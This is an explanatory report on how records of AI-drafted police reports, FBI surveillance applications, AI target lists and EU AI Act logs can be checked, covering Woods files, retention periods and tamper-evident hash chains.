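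In 2026 a second bill, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have made agencies publish which safeguard settings they use. The Senate passed it with no votes against, but the House killed it on 6 March by striking its enacting clause, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). The settings affect how much time Draft One saves. The sheriff's office in Summit County considered planted errors necessary, but found that removing them used up much of the time saved, and dropped the software after its trial. Sever told the Park Record that he had not known the setting existed.

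### Comparing the recording, the draft and the report

A department that keeps all three can trace many errors to the stage where they arose. The first three rows below use the invented case of the two brothers. The last two concern a claim about something the recording did not capture.

| Recording | First draft | Signed report | What a checker can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man denies it | "He admitted pushing his brother" | The same | The error arose before editing, and the officer signed it |
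| The man denies it | "He denied pushing his brother" | "He admitted pushing his brother" | Somebody introduced the error while editing |
| The man denies it | "He admitted pushing his brother" | "He denied pushing his brother" | Somebody caught the error in time |
| Nothing about alcohol | Nothing about alcohol | "He smelled of alcohol" | Somebody added the claim while editing, and the recording can't confirm it |
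| Nothing about alcohol | "He smelled of alcohol" | The same | The software invented the claim, or the officer supplied it before drafting |

Records of corrected errors are useful to police chiefs as well as courts. With a few hundred stored drafts, a department could count how often the software invents a confession and how often officers catch the invention. Before the retention feature, a department could do this only by saving drafts by hand.

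The last row shows the weak point in how Axon has applied the California rule. The officer may have typed "smelled of alcohol" into the notes box before the program wrote anything. Axon does not store what officers type or say at that stage, and the audit trail records only that they added something. In departments that use Axon's records system, the program also draws on what the officer has already entered in the report's other fields. The "first draft" can therefore contain the officer's own claims, although the law defines it as text produced solely by AI. A checker who finds a false sentence in the draft can't be sure that the software introduced it.

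Keeping the notes would solve most of this problem, but the law doesn't require keeping them or the transcript. The transcript belongs in the record too, because the transcription software might have written "I did" where the man said "I didn't", in which case the drafting model repeated an error already in the transcript.

A smaller difficulty is that an officer can generate several drafts, by asking for a shorter or longer version or by discarding a draft and adding details for another try. If the system kept only the first, a checker might compare the final report with a draft the officer never edited.

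### What the camera did not record

An officer may report that a driver smelled of alcohol, or that a man reached for his waistband while the camera pointed the other way. Comparing the first draft with the final report may show that the officer added the sentence, but not that it is true. Checking that requires other evidence, such as a breath test, a second officer's camera or a witness. The video can also help check details missing from the audio, which is all that Draft One uses.

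Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they see and decide, so that the draft will include it. This helps with later checking, because a recording of an officer saying "I can smell alcohol" at 22:14 shows that the officer made the claim before knowing how the case would develop. But the recording is evidence only that the officer said it. If the draft turns the remark into "The driver smelled of alcohol", it removes the attribution, much as the formal report on the Chinese ship may have done with the chatbot's guess. Someone who then checks the report against the audio will hear the remark and may mistake it for independent confirmation of the officer's claim.

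The officer's memory may not be independent of the draft either. Ferguson warned that people who compare notes tend to absorb each other's observations, and that an officer could do the same with an AI draft and later testify to what the software wrote. The testimony would then match the report even if the software had introduced an error. If the officer wrote a few lines from memory before opening the draft, and kept them, the court could compare them with both the report and the testimony.

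## A supporting document for every fact in FBI surveillance applications

FBI agents who ask a secret court for permission to wiretap someone must have a document to support every fact they assert. This isn't always required in police reports, where an officer may write that a driver smelled of alcohol with no document to support it. The FBI's rule dates from 2001 and wasn't created because of AI, but its history is a long test of whether such record-keeping works.

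The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears applications under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. Its judges authorise wiretaps and searches if the government shows probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Only the government takes part, and targets generally get no chance to dispute the facts, even afterwards. A false statement that a defence lawyer would challenge in an ordinary criminal case can therefore go unnoticed.

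The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that the judges held a special session in November 2000 on "the troubling number of inaccurate FBI affidavits" and barred one agent from appearing before them. PBS NewsHour's *Federal Court Refuses to Widen Justice Dept. Surveillance Powers* (2002) reported "misstatements and omissions" in about 75 applications. Many of the errors concerned whether criminal prosecutors were involved in intelligence work. The FBI responded in April 2001 with *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Procedures to Ensure Accuracy*, a memorandum by one of its lawyers, Woods (2001). Agents still call its rules the Woods procedures.

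### What goes into a Woods file

Suppose an application states that the target received $9,000 from a foreign company on 4 May. The case agent, who runs the investigation, must put a document that supports this in a "Woods file". FBI policy calls for the "most authoritative documents" that exist, so the bank's record would be better than a colleague's summary of it.

*Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes the other steps. The agent searches FBI databases for criminal investigations of the target and for any past work the target did as an FBI informant. If the application relies on an informant, the agent who handles that informant, or another authorised person, must confirm the application's account of the informant's reliability. The case agent then signs a form stating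 that the file supports every fact, and a supervisor reviews the file and signs too. Some facts are too secret for the file, so staff at headquarters confirm those separately.

An order against a US person, a legal category that includes citizens and permanent residents, lasts up to 90 days. To renew it, the agent must verify every old fact again as well as any new ones. Fourteen applications that the Department later rechecked contained about 2,651 factual assertions, or roughly 190 each.

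### The Carter Page applications

The best-known failure concerned Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The FBI was investigating whether people associated with the campaign were coordinating with Russian interference in the election, and it obtained four successive orders to surveil him between October 2016 and June 2017. DOJ OIG's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019), which drew on more than a million documents and over 170 interviews, identified at least 17 significant errors or omissions, seven of them in the first application. The inspectors found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to seek surveillance, but they received no satisfactory explanation for the errors. The Justice Department later concluded that at least two of the four applications had not established probable cause.

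The first application relied heavily on reports by Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer whom a research firm had hired to look into Trump's ties to Russia. One report claimed that Page had secretly met the head of a Russian energy company in Moscow. Government lawyers told the inspectors that when an application attributes a fact to an informant, the Woods procedures require proof only that the informant said it. Steele's report was therefore an adequate supporting document for the sentence about what he had reported. It would also pass Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test. But the FBI had no information that corroborated Steele's specific allegations against Page.

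How well a supporting document proves a fact depends on the type of document. A bank's record of a transfer is hard to dispute unless it was forged or contains a clerical error. By contrast, Steele was not the original source of any factual claim in his reports. He relied on a main source, who relied on a network of other people, so the reports were several steps away from anyone who could have seen the events they described. When the FBI interviewed the main source, he contradicted key parts of the reports. The later applications described him as "truthful and cooperative" without mentioning the contradictions.

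### Facts that nobody put in

Five of the seven problems in the first application were omissions. The FBI had recorded denials by Page and another adviser but left them out. It also left out that another US agency had approved Page as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013. Page had told that agency about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers, including one whom the application cited as evidence against him. According to a case summary for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2019), the FBI had opened a counterintelligence investigation into one of Steele's key sources a few days before it applied, but did not tell the judge.

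A Woods file can't reveal most omissions, because it contains only documents that support statements in the application. A supervisor who checks each of those statements against the file won't find facts that were left out. To find them, a reviewer has to start with everything the investigators knew and ask what the judge should have been told. The database searches do cover two subjects, criminal investigations and past work for the FBI, but they don't cover work with other agencies, such as Page's.

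In September 2016, one of the Department's lawyers asked the case agent whether Page had a relationship with the other agency. The agent replied that it was "dated" and outside the scope of the case, although the FBI had received the correct dates a month earlier. Before the last renewal, the supervisor who had to swear to the application wanted a definite answer. An FBI lawyer inserted the words "not a source" into an email from the other agency and sent it to the supervisor, who then signed. Someone checking only the FBI's altered copy would have thought the matter settled, but comparing it with the email the other agency sent would have exposed the change.

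The other two problems in the first application were false or unsupported claims, which the procedures were designed to catch. The application wrongly stated that prosecutors had used Steele's earlier reporting in criminal proceedings. His handler told the inspectors that he would not have approved the sentence, but nobody had asked him. The application also stated that Steele had not given information directly to the press, on the grounds that he had shared his research only with the FBI and his client. But a document in the Woods file showed that he had also given it to the State Department.

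Careful use of the file would therefore probably have caught two of the seven problems. *It Turns Out Carter Page Was Not Special* (2020), by the national security commentator emptywheel, counts 8 claims in the first application and 16 in the last that the Woods file did not support. But at most four of the file errors concerned matters that the Department later considered material, according to emptywheel's *DOJ’s Accounting of Its FISA Errors Cannot Be Compared to the Carter Page Report* (2020). An auditor who counted gaps in the file would have learned that the agents were careless, but not what was most seriously wrong with the applications.

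### Twenty-nine more applications

To find out whether the Page case was unusual, the inspectors visited eight FBI field offices and chose 29 applications from the more than 700 that those offices had submitted between October 2014 and September 2019. They compared the facts in each application with its Woods file. They did not look for omissions or for support outside that file, and did not judge how serious each problem was.

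*Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) reported the first results. The FBI could not find the original file for four applications, and in three of those cases did not know whether one had ever existed. The inspectors found problems in all 25 files they could read, with an average of about 20 per application and about 65 in the worst. Some agents said they verified only the new facts in a renewal, contrary to FBI policy.

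The court then ordered the government to assess the errors. FBI lawyers rechecked the 29 applications against all of the Bureau's records, and the Department reported 209 errors in 27 of them. The 2021 audit sorts the errors as follows.

| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 4 | The application stated that the target had expressed support for an organisation, but not that the target did so to provoke law enforcement |
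| Different from the source document | 93 | The target returned from a country of counterintelligence concern, but the document named a country on another continent |
| Wrong date | 42 | Someone reviewed records in July 2015, and the application gave November |
| Typing error | 38 | "Will be ready" instead of "I'll be ready" |
| No supporting document found anywhere | 17 | Information supposedly came from the target's relative, but the file showed only that an informant had supplied it |
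| Wrong source | 15 | The application attributed an informant's report to public social media |

The inspectors counted, by coincidence, another 209 cases in which the Woods file lacked adequate documents but the FBI later found them elsewhere. An outsider with access only to the file could not have distinguished these supported facts from the 17 for which nobody found any support.

The Department replied that none of the 209 errors had affected probable cause. The FBI pointed out that, for the first 14 applications, it had flagged only 64 of about 2,651 assertions and considered only one of those 64 material. That is an error rate of 2.4%, which is respectable for long documents that busy agents compile by hand. One field office complained that the inspectors wanted "picture perfect Woods binders" at the expense of the facts that mattered.

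The complaint is reasonable for typing errors, but staff who decide for themselves which facts matter may decide wrongly. In 30 cases field staff insisted that there was no error, but the Department later reported one to the court. One office called an omission "not material", but the Department's lawyers ruled that it was material. Officials also publicly described the total of material errors as "only two", and it later rose to four.

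The assessment wasn't independent either. The lawyers who decided which errors were material belonged to the office that drafts the applications, and the inspectors made no judgment of their own. The table also doesn't show how many important facts the 29 applications left out. It includes some omissions, among them two of the four material errors, but the FBI's recheck concentrated on whether the stated facts had support. The missing context in the first row appeared in the supporting evidence, so reading a whole document, rather than just the line that matches, can catch some omissions.

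### How the files decayed

The audits contain no figures for the first years after 2001, so they can't show that agents ever followed the procedures well. They do show how individual files went missing or lost documents. FBI policy required agents to create a Woods file, but not to keep it for any particular time or in any particular place. Files went missing when agents moved to other offices, and some field offices thought that staff had destroyed files after closing the case. Some agents kept a single file through several renewals and removed documents that the latest application no longer needed, which they called "cannibalising". The file then no longer supported the earlier applications.

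The FBI searched for the files behind more than 7,000 applications and found that at least 183, or about 2.6%, were missing or incomplete. When the inspectors asked for 29 files, the originals of four, or 14%, were missing. A sample of 29 is too small for the difference between these rates to mean much, although the inspectors regarded 183 as a minimum. The FBI told the court that it had accounted for 100% of its Woods files, a figure that included files its staff had just reassembled. A reassembled file may prove that support exists today, but it can't show what the agent had when the judge signed the order.

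Supervisors had approved the files, but a signature was usually the only record of their review, so the inspectors could not tell whether a supervisor had read every document or none. The pharmacist's approval in the vaccine example likewise showed agreement but not whether anything had been checked.

Lawyers in each field office and in the Department had been reviewing samples of applications for years. Horowitz's staff read 34 of their reports, which covered 42 applications and listed about 390 problems. But the reviewers told field offices in advance which applications they would examine, so agents had time to gather documents. The reviews therefore tested whether support existed by the day of the review, not whether it had already been in the file. FBI headquarters also never analysed the results for patterns, so the same problems continued.

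emptywheel's *Cross Filings NSD Figures Out How Woods Procedures Are Supposed to Work* (2020) proposes a better order. Reviewers would first take a set of files without warning and compare them with the applications. Only then would they announce a visit and give agents the chance to find missing documents. The first step tests the record and the second tests the claims. The inspectors' audit worked in much the same way, which is why it could separate unsupported facts from badly filed ones.

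### What the FBI changed

In December 2019 the FBI's director ordered more than 40 corrective actions, and new rules followed in July 2021. Agents now keep a separate Woods file for every application, electronically unless secrecy prevents it, and retain it as long as the main case file. They must number or otherwise mark each factual assertion that needs a supporting document. Headquarters, rather than the field office, chooses which applications the local lawyers review, and the Justice Department's lawyers no longer give advance notice of their own reviews.

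Two changes deal with omissions. Supervisors must attest that the Department's lawyers have received all information that might reasonably call the application's accuracy into question. An omission can then make the attestation a false statement by a named person, and an investigator can check it against what the FBI had received by the date of the attestation. The Department's lawyers also began "completeness reviews" in May 2020, looking for material facts that an application left out. They reviewed 42 applications in about six months and described the work as useful but slow.

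The inspectors published their audit almost three months after the new rules took effect, but all 29 applications they examined predated them, so their figures describe the old system. They considered the FBI's and the Department's responses good enough to close five of the audit's ten recommendations. The FBI was still considering how somebody outside the investigation could verify the file before an application goes to court. It said its new electronic system would organise, index and export documents, and did not mention using AI to draft or check applications.

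### Ten thousand premises

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, roughly the number that US forces hit on the first day of the war with Iran. Each rests on ten factual premises, such as who uses the building and whether civilians sleep there. If a person needs five minutes to compare one premise with its document, the calculation is:

- premises that need a supporting document: 1,000 × 10 = 10,000
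- time to check them all: 10,000 × 5 minutes = 50,000 minutes, or about 833 hours
- people needed to finish in one eight-hour day: 833 ÷ 8 = about 104

The list could need fewer than 10,000 documents, because one satellite image may support several premises. But one day's target list still contains about as many facts as 53 FBI applications. The Bureau submitted 3,399 applications on US persons in five years, or about 13 a week, so 53 is roughly four weeks' worth. People would still have to read the documents, even though software can attach 10,000 of them in minutes.

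Random sampling reduces the amount of reading. Once the list is final, a reviewer from outside the targeting staff picks targets at random and checks all ten premises for each. Sampling whole targets is better than sampling single premises, because one unsupported premise can be enough to make a strike wrong. If 1% of premises were unsupported and the errors were independent, 9.6% of targets (1 − 0.99¹⁰) would have at least one unsupported premise.

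| Targets checked | Premises checked | Time at five minutes each | What the reviewer can conclude if all have support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 600 | 50 hours | With 95% confidence, fewer than 50 of the 1,000 targets have an unsupported premise |
| 300 | 3,000 | 250 hours | With 95% confidence, fewer than 9 do |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 833 hours | None do |

A less clear-cut result is more likely. If 6 of the 60 targets had an unsupported premise, the reviewer could estimate that about 5% to 20% of the whole list, or 50 to 200 targets, did too. Seven people could do this check in a day, and the result would be a strong reason to hold the list back.

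This works only if the sample is random. The inspectors chose their 29 applications by judgment, so they could not generalize the results to the other applications. If the 25 readable files had been a random sample, finding problems in all 25 would have let the inspectors conclude, with 95% confidence, that at least 89% of such files had problems.

Sampling measures the quality of a list but can't clear any single target on it. A sample of 60 from the list of 1,000 would have had only a 6% chance of including the school in Minab, so commanders would still need each target checked before a strike and the list searched for known dangers such as old images. Sampling also shares a weakness with the Woods procedures if the reviewer reads only the attached documents, because contrary evidence may be stored elsewhere. Such a reviewer would have missed the analyst's remark about Minab. Searching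 other systems for contrary evidence would add an hour per target, or 60 hours for the sample and 1,000 for the full list.

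## The logging duties of the EU AI Act

Unlike the Woods procedures, which require a document to support a statement of fact, the European Union's AI Act requires the software itself to generate a log, whatever people later conclude from its output. The duty covers only "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because people use them for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, biometrics and law enforcement. Others belong to products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The duty would probably not apply to a general chatbot that an officer asks about old football fixtures, even in an EU country, because looking up fixtures is not a use listed in Annex III.

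The Act divides the logging duties between the provider, which develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. When a police force buys face-recognition software, the vendor is the provider and the force is the deployer.

### What every high-risk system must record

Article 12(1) requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from a German engineering association, lists the three purposes in Article 12(2): detecting risks and significant modifications, letting the provider monitor the system after sale, and letting the deployer monitor it in use. All three concern how the system performs over time, not reconstructing a single decision, although a log may help with that.

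According to aai-institute's *Record keeping*, providers have to work out for themselves what to log, based on their risk assessment and the system's intended purpose. Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) adds that the word "traceability", which describes the logs' purpose, appears once in the Act's provisions on documentation and record-keeping and is not defined there.

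Suppose recruitment software rejects an applicant because it found no driving licence in her CV, although she mentions one on the second page. The software logs only "application 318, score 42, 09:14, model version 3.1". This entry could well satisfy Article 12, but it omits the false premise, "no driving licence", so nobody could discover from it that the software had missed a page. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) similarly concludes that a bare log may meet part of the recording duty and still provide no evidence that anyone could have overseen the decision, as Article 14 requires.

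*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors can miss failures in how people and software divide the work, such as a reviewer not really exercising oversight.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the fields open, since one article has to cover both lifts and credit scores, and a fixed list would suit neither. The draft international standard on AI logging, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, also notes that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. However, this flexibility lets a provider choose fields that help it maintain the software but are of no use to a rejected applicant.

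### Face recognition and Article 12(3)

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, in which software recognises people, typically at a distance, without their active involvement. Under Article 12(3), reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, such a system must at least be able to record:

- the date and time at which each use started and ended
- the reference database against which the system checked the input
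- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

In a hypothetical case, police in an EU city investigate a shop theft in January 2029. They use software that came onto the market in 2028 to compare a still from the shop's camera with a database of custody photographs. The software reports a match with a man the police once arrested and released. Two officers confirm the match, and a patrol holds the man for three hours before his employer shows that he was at work during the theft.

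The factual premise was that the man in the custody photograph was the person in the still. The still is the most useful of the four items for checking this because it is the evidence itself. An investigator can put it beside the man's face and judge whether the match was reasonable. Under the general duty alone, the log might contain only the time of an alert.

The database entry identifies the reference database that the input was checked against. But a provider could read this item as requiring only a name, such as "custody photographs", and police add and delete photographs all the time. As with the target entry for the Minab school, the investigator needs to know what the database contained at the recorded time of the search.

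The log includes the officers' names because Article 14(5) forbids anyone to act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police from this requirement where it would be disproportionate. An investigator can question the people named, but the names, like the supervisors' signatures on Woods files, don't show what anyone checked.

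Article 12(3) does not mention the custody photograph that matched, its similarity score, the score the police required for a match, or any other candidates the software returned. Its list is only a minimum, so a provider may record them too.

Article 12(3) also covers only input that led to a match. Suppose the police ran three stills of the thief and only one matched. They need not keep the other two, even though those failures count against the premise. The limit makes more sense for a live camera in a railway station, where keeping every input would mean storing the faces of thousands of people whom nobody suspects.

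### A complaint after eight months

*Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) summarises Article 19 as requiring providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) gives deployers the same duty for the logs they control. Both articles allow other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, to set a different period. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

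If the police run the software on their own servers, the vendor may have no logs. The only copy would then be with the police force the man is complaining about.

He complains in September 2029, eight months after the stop. The six months ended in July.

| What an investigator needs | Does the Act require a record? | Must the record still exist? |
|---|---|---|
| The still from the shop's camera | Yes | No |
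| The name of the database and the time of the search | Yes | No |
| The identity of the officers who confirmed the match | Yes | No |
| The custody photograph and the similarity score | Not expressly | No |
| An entry about the search in the police file | Yes, under Article 26(10) | The Act sets no period |
| The software's technical documentation, including its testing | Yes, under Articles 11 and 18 | Yes, until ten years after the system came onto the market |

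An authority could therefore learn how the software performed in tests but might never see the image it got wrong. The still may survive elsewhere, for instance in the file on the theft, which national law may require the police to keep for years. The man's lawyer could argue that six months was too short for police software, because people often complain later than that. But the Act does not define a suitable period, and the police could reply that they had a duty to delete his data.

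California requires police to keep an AI-written draft for as long as they keep the report it became. The EU AI Act's minimum retention period for logs does not depend on how long the record of the decision is kept, so a log can be deleted while an arrest based on the system's output is still on file.

As an affected person, the man may also complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an online edition of the text. If the authority makes a reasoned request, Article 21 entitles it to the logs that the provider controls. The Act gives the man no right to see these logs.

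He can also ask the police for an explanation under Article 86. The right covers decisions that deployers base on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other laws can restrict the right, which is a serious limit in police cases.

Article 86 does not require the police to keep evidence for as long as someone might ask for an explanation. They could answer in September that the software had reported a match and that two officers had confirmed it. That explanation might be accurate, but without the evidence, the man who asked could not check it. If the officers also explained why the two faces had looked alike, they would be relying on memory.

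### The draft standards

Most providers will look to technical standards for the fields that Article 12 leaves open. If the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Two logging standards are in preparation, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, which refers to it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international text had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. The comment period ended on 20 August. CEN, the European standards body, expects to publish its own version of each in May and June 2027.

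VDE's guide summarises the fields in the 2025 draft of the international standard:

- error codes and messages, with their severity, their impact and the state of the system
- how the system handled the error, including the failed operation, further attempts, fallbacks, warnings to users and recovery
- times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities

These fields would be useful to an engineer, but most would be empty in the recruitment example because the software didn't register an error. The draft also calls for logging when a user makes a request, when the system returns the outcome, when an input lies outside the system's intended domain, and when a person intervenes. An entry about the request could in principle preserve the CV, depending on how much of it the provider chose to store.

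*prEN 18229-1*, CEN's draft European standard of May 2026, defines traceability, a term the Act leaves undefined. For Article 12, it means being able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on sale and stayed within its intended purpose. The face-recognition software could have passed this test even when it identified the wrong man, because every such system makes some false matches.

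Other parts of the draft would help more with checking facts. Its examples of loggable events include changes in a sensor's temperature reading, so a hospital that followed it could have kept the 11 °C reading that was missing from its alert log. An "event" can also be something expected that did not happen, such as a second officer's confirmation. Where a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the logs must last until people can identify the harm and trace its cause. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, and the man's loss of three hours is irreversible, so on that reading his logs should have been kept for longer than the six months. But the draft may still change, and standards of this kind are voluntary.

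### When the duties begin

The duties were due to begin in August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The recitals of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) list the late preparation of standards and delays in setting up national authorities among the reasons. On 20 November 2026, Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) still gave both dates and stressed that they are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

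Many systems will be exempt for longer. The Act covers a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities have a final deadline to comply, which the original Act set at 2 August 2030. If the police in the example had bought their software in 2027, it might not have had to produce any Article 12 logs in January 2029.

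The European Commission may also reduce the logging duties for some Annex I products. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, it must decide by 2 August 2027 where other product laws give equivalent protection, and it can then limit requirements, including those in Articles 12 and 19.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, which the Omnibus left unchanged (*Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). But the rules that classify systems as high-risk start later, with the postponed chapter. Somebody who asks for an explanation today may therefore be told that no system is legally high-risk yet.

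### Keeping less personal data

Data-protection law restricts how long personal data can be kept. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose and forbids keeping it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. Directive 2016/680 sets similar rules for police work.

A log entry linking the man to a theft could harm him if another officer found it years later, but deleting it would remove the best evidence for his complaint that the police made a mistake. In police cases, the data-protection authority will usually also supervise the AI Act's biometric rules, so one body may have to decide whether a force deleted a log too early or kept it too long.

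*Accountability Capture* (2025) argues that keeping records for accountability can itself cause harm, which organisations may need to mitigate. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) recommends written policies on retention and deletion that are consistent with the GDPR. Such a policy could set different retention periods for different fields. For example, it could allow software version numbers to be kept for decades, since they identify nobody, but require a much stronger justification for keeping images of faces that long.

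Both draft standards also define de-identification, which removes the link between data and the person it describes. De-identified records would be enough for many purposes of Article 12, such as counting false matches by month, but not for checking the man's complaint, because nobody can compare his face with a blurred one.

A more promising option is restriction, in which an organisation keeps data but stops using it for ordinary purposes. Both the GDPR and the police directive provide for it. The GDPR gives people this right when they need the data for a legal claim, and the police directive requires restriction instead of erasure when the data must be kept as evidence. The man's still image would then remain available to an investigator but not to an officer looking for suspects. This works only if he asks before the police delete the log, so he has to know that software picked him out.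 A note given to him on his release, with the time of the match and the planned deletion date, would have been enough.

Data-protection law also requires some records. Article 25 of the police directive requires automated police systems to log each time someone consults or discloses personal data. The log must include the date, time and justification and, as far as possible, the person's identity. An investigator might learn from it who opened the custody photograph and why, but not how closely the photograph resembled the still.

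### Military and national security uses

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private company. An army in an EU country could therefore use software like Maven to recommend targets without keeping any Article 12 log. Because the exclusion covers only exclusive use, if the army lent a system to the police for ordinary criminal investigations, the Act would apply to that use (recital 24).

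The same recital describes public international law as the more suitable framework for lethal force. That law includes the duty to verify targets, which the UN mission applied to the Minab strike, but it does not require a log.

The European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty separate from the EU, also binds security services. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that intelligence services should keep detailed records at each stage of bulk interception of communications so that an independent authority can supervise them. In *Privacy International* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law can also apply when a government requires telecoms companies to hand over data for national security. Its reasoning covers the companies' obligations and does not extend to agencies that collect the data themselves.

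## Tamper-evident logs and claims that a log can settle

The log in the face-recognition example would be little help to the man police wrongly held if somebody had changed it in the eight months before he complained. Engineers can make a log tamper-evident, so that anyone who checks it later can detect a change. The technique is old and requires few resources, but it protects only what is already in the log.

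### Hashes and hash chains

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text or file of any length. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 64 letters and digits. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same hash.

In a hash chain, every record includes the hash of the record before it. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta, researchers who wanted to prove when a document existed. The table below shows three chained records from the vaccine example, with invented hashes of only four characters.

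| Record | Text | Hash of the previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensor in refrigerator 3 read 11 °C from 07:30 to 13:30 | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:02, software advises destroying batch 4471 | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | 14:03, pharmacist approves destruction | a94b | 52d0 |

Suppose the batch turns out to have been good, and somebody at the software company wants the pharmacist to take the blame. They change "destroying" to "quarantining" in record 2. The hash of record 2 is now e3f8, but record 3 still contains a94b. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will see the mismatch.

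The editor can repair the chain by writing e3f8 into record 3, which changes that record's own hash from 52d0 to 1b67. In a longer log they would have to do the same for every later record, but a computer can do that quickly. The chain is then consistent again, and only someone who noted the last hash, 52d0, before the edit can tell that the log has changed.

A hash chain alone cannot reveal that the last record was deleted, because no later record refers to it. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, tested this on simulated logs by deleting one randomly chosen record in each of 2,000 trials. Checking the chain alone detected 88.2% of the deletions, and in the other trials the missing record was the last one. When the software also kept a regular signed statement of the latest hash, the checks detected all 2,000 deletions. In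 a long log, a random deletion would rarely hit the last record, but a person covering up a recent mistake would choose which record to delete, and it may be the last one.

### Who should hold the last hash

Someone the hospital does not control has to hold the copy of the last hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust an organisation that runs its own append-only log, which is a log the organisation can add entries to but is not supposed to remove them from. The holder could be an auditor, a time-stamping service or a public blockchain. It receives only the hash, which reveals nothing about the hospital's patients or medicines. Its copy would also expose a hospital that gave one version of the log to a court and another to the supplier.

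Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, put a new hash on a public blockchain after every 100 events, which costs $2.30 per 100,000 events. They consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on a neutral third party. Otherwise, a time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler.

How often the organisation deposits a hash also matters. If the hospital deposits one only at midnight, somebody can rewrite the 14:02 alert until then without leaving a trace in the chain.

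After a file is deleted, an investigator can use its hash to authenticate another copy, though not to recover the file. Bindschaedler and colleagues store the content of each event separately from its hash, so an organisation could delete the content and keep the hash. Suppose the police in the face-recognition example had deleted the shop's still after six months and kept its hash. If the shop had kept the original file, an investigator could confirm that the police had searched with exactly that image. A resized or re-saved version would not match, even if it looked the same.

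### Proving that one record belongs to a million

With a simple chain, checking an old record against the last hash means going through every record written since. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each record, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until a single top hash remains.

Suppose a log has eight records and the hospital wants to prove to the supplier that record 3 is one of them. The supplier already has the top hash from an outside party. The hospital sends record 3 and three other hashes, and the supplier's software takes these steps:

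- it hashes record 3 and combines the result with the hash of record 4
- it combines that result with the hash for records 1 and 2
- it combines that result with the hash for records 5 to 8, which should give the top hash

Each step doubles the number of records covered, so three hashes are enough for 2³ = 8 records and twenty for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof for one record in a million takes 640 bytes, and the supplier sees none of the other records. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier design by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

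The largest use of the method is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. Under the IETF's standard for these logs, *RFC 9162*, a log issues signed timestamps for certificates, and anyone who has seen one can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the operator can't supply the proof, that is evidence that the log is not working correctly. Police could give a similar signed receipt to everyone they stop after a computer match. If the log entry later disappeared, the receipt would be evidence that it had existed.

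### What a matching hash proves

If a log matches a hash that an outsider received on 3 March, its contents have not changed since 3 March. The match does not show that the records were accurate or complete to begin with. If the refrigerator is at 6 °C but its sensor reads five degrees too high, the log will preserve the false reading of 11 °C.

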